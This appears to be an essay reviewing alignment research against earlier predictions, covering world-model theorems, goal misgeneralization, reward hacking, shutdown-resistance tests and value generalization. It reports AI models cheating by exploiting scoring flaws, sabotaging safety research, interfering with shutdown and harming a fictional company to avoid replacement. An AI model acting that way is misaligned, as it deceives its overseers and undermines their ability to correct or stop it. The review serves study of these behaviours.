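The Sokoban network learned part of a model of its game, though its training didn't supply one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. This result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations because the world is its own best model.

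The theorem concerns an agent that people can give different goals, each a sequence of subgoals to complete in order. The depth, n, is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, its chance of achieving any goal up to that depth must be at least 80% of the best possible chance.

Suppose the coffee robot spills the coffee on 10% of its trips across the thick carpet. We could ask it to cross 100 times and aim to spill either at most k times or more than k times, signaling its choice with its first action. A competent robot will choose "more than 2" over "at most 2", and "at most 20" over "more than 20". It will switch when k is about 10, which reveals the 10% spill rate even if nobody can find that number in its network.

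If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in an estimate like this is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the carpet, with δ at 0.2, the error is at most 0.15 if the robot can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.015 if it can handle goals of depth 1,001. An agent that can achieve longer sequences of goals must therefore have learned more about its world. This doesn't hold for an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices don't determine the probabilities at all, even if it performs perfectly.

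The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though the estimates are less accurate for agents that randomize.

These results support the view that a sufficiently capable robot will have a lot of information about its surroundings, however its engineers trained it. They don't show that the robot compares plans, because its choices could reflect this information without any such comparison. Since people supply the goals in the theorem, it also doesn't show whether an agent will develop its own.

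The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot that someone can permanently switch off doesn't satisfy this assumption, and neither does a Sokoban player who can get a box stuck in a corner. So we can't use the theorem to prove that a capable robot understands its off switch, although it would be surprising if the robot understood everything in the office except the switch.

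### Learning the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

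Success rates alone can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but often only because the coin was in its way. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the small difference could come from the first agent being better at dodging.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent learned to find the coin anywhere in the level if the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. More varied training may be harder to arrange for an AI that runs a company, since its developers would have to know which situations to vary.

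Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated the CoinRun result with their maze agent, as had Matthew Barnett with his lunar lander. Turner's account of reward also predicts it, because running to the right accompanied every reward. The result therefore confirmed a prediction but doesn't help researchers choose between the theories behind it. No one can tell from the behaviour alone whether the agent searched or followed rules.

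Newer work tries to predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to pursue one object, or one object and then another, observes what they prefer in unfamiliar environments, and measures how closely a mathematical model predicts those preferences. If this approach worked for large systems, researchers could argue about measured training histories instead of whether training resembles evolution.

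Arghal and colleagues tested a language model agent in small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked its path, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But a key also influenced its behaviour when there was nothing to unlock. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. We would expect a planner to fetch a key it needs, but the agent's attraction to useless keys looks more like a habit.

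### Cheating and reward

Turner's claim that reward shapes agents without becoming their goal is harder to test. A robot that delivers an empty cup might have reward as its goal, or it might be repeating behavior that worked in training.

In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for instance by exploiting flaws in the scoring. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no every time. This behaviour comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But o3 cheated in under 1% of attempts at a larger set of tasks. The difference may be because o3 could see how the research tasks were scored. If so, it was taking the score into account when it could, as Paul Christiano's argument implies.

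Two other experiments from 2025 fit Turner's account better. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. It then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour went away. Both versions earned reward by cheating, so a theory of what the model learned has to include what cheating meant in context.

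In the other experiment, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner asked a model to solve problems under instructions that encouraged cheating. They discarded every answer in which it cheated, removed the instructions, and trained the model on the remaining answers. The model then cheated more often, apparently because its reasoning in those answers still dwelt on cheating. If training simply taught models to want whatever their trainers approve, the model should have cheated less. The training was closer to imitation than to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward.

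AI agents also pick up cheating from each other. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models. Of the agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after a teammate got away with it, and they went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others.

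Vaid's results show that cheating spreads between agents, but they aren't strong evidence against Turner. Agents were still likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat rejected. A rejection should have deterred agents that were mainly seeking reward, so copying seems a better explanation. However, even a rejected cheat can reveal a shortcut, which reward-seeking agents might try to use more successfully.

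These findings don't refute Turner's original argument, which concerned networks with no concept of reward, but some critics expect any sufficiently knowledgeable model to pursue reward. People are a partial counterexample, because many of us would refuse to leave our families for a machine that simulated a perfect life. The evidence so far supports the weaker conclusion that some models sometimes prioritize a high score over the task, but it doesn't show that reward is their main goal.

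### Shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether language models would resist being turned off, as Omohundro and Russell had predicted machines with goals would. It gave the models simple math problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown in some runs, even when told to allow it.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions caused the resistance. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they pointed out that Palisade had told the models both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

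Palisade's researchers then tested more models with clearer instructions. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that resistance usually fell but did not always disappear, and that it reached 97% in some conditions. The rate depended on how clearly the instructions gave shutdown priority, where the instructions were placed, and whether the prompt suggested self-preservation.

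The predicted behaviour occurred, but perhaps not for the predicted reason. The models may have been planning to finish their task, as the theory assumes, or training on difficult problems may have given them a general habit of removing obstacles. Or they may have been imitating stories about defiant machines.

These explanations predict different behavior. A model that resists shutdown as part of a plan to finish its task should stop resisting once the task is done, while a model acting from habit might continue. A model that is imitating stories should resist more when the prompt resembles one. The effect of self-preservation wording gives some support to the imitation explanation, and the effect of clearer instructions suggests that confusion explains many of the original cases. Neither effect fits well with a fixed goal of staying on.

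In 2025, Anthropic ran a different kind of test, placing models in invented companies where they learned that they were about to be replaced. Many of them chose to harm the company or its staff when they had no other way to avoid being replaced. That same year, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticized much of the research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper controls and reading human motives into models. I think these tests show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use. The models were also much less capable than today's.

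### Do good values carry over?

Yudkowsky, unlike Shah, expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its willingness to accept correction. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested a modest version of this prediction on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026).

Training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits, which is the kind of failure Yudkowsky would expect. But training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. This fits Byrnes's view that language models get much of their character from imitation.

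Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging assessment in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true if a few methods generalize well and most don't. Neither settles the disagreement between Shah and Yudkowsky, which was about an AI powerful enough to prevent people from correcting it.

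### How the predictions did

Researchers published most of these predictions before the experiments, but they rarely gave probabilities or said what would prove the predictions wrong. The table omits the Bayesian prediction that a robot will defer when it is unsure what a person wants, because none of these experiments varied that uncertainty. The experiments are also a better test of the theories than of the people who hold them, because nobody seems to have asked researchers from the different traditions to forecast the results.

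| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training can produce networks that search internally (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) | Probes and interventions in Sokoban networks, 2024–2025 | Held for planning; an explicit internal objective is debatable |
| Agents can competently pursue the wrong goal (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) | CoinRun with the coin moved, 2021 | Held, though more varied training fixed it |
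| Agents will not mainly value reward for its own sake (Turner, 2022) | Cheating by language models, 2025–2026 | Unsettled; some models put the score first, but habit and imitation explain much of the cheating |
| Machines with goals will resist shutdown (Omohundro, 2008; Russell, 2019) | Language models warned of a shutdown, 2025 | Some resisted, but wording had a large effect and the cause is unclear |
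| Abilities will carry over but acceptance of correction will not (Yudkowsky, 2021) | Different kinds of alignment training for Claude, 2026 | Mixed for good behaviour in general; not tested on an AI that could prevent correction |
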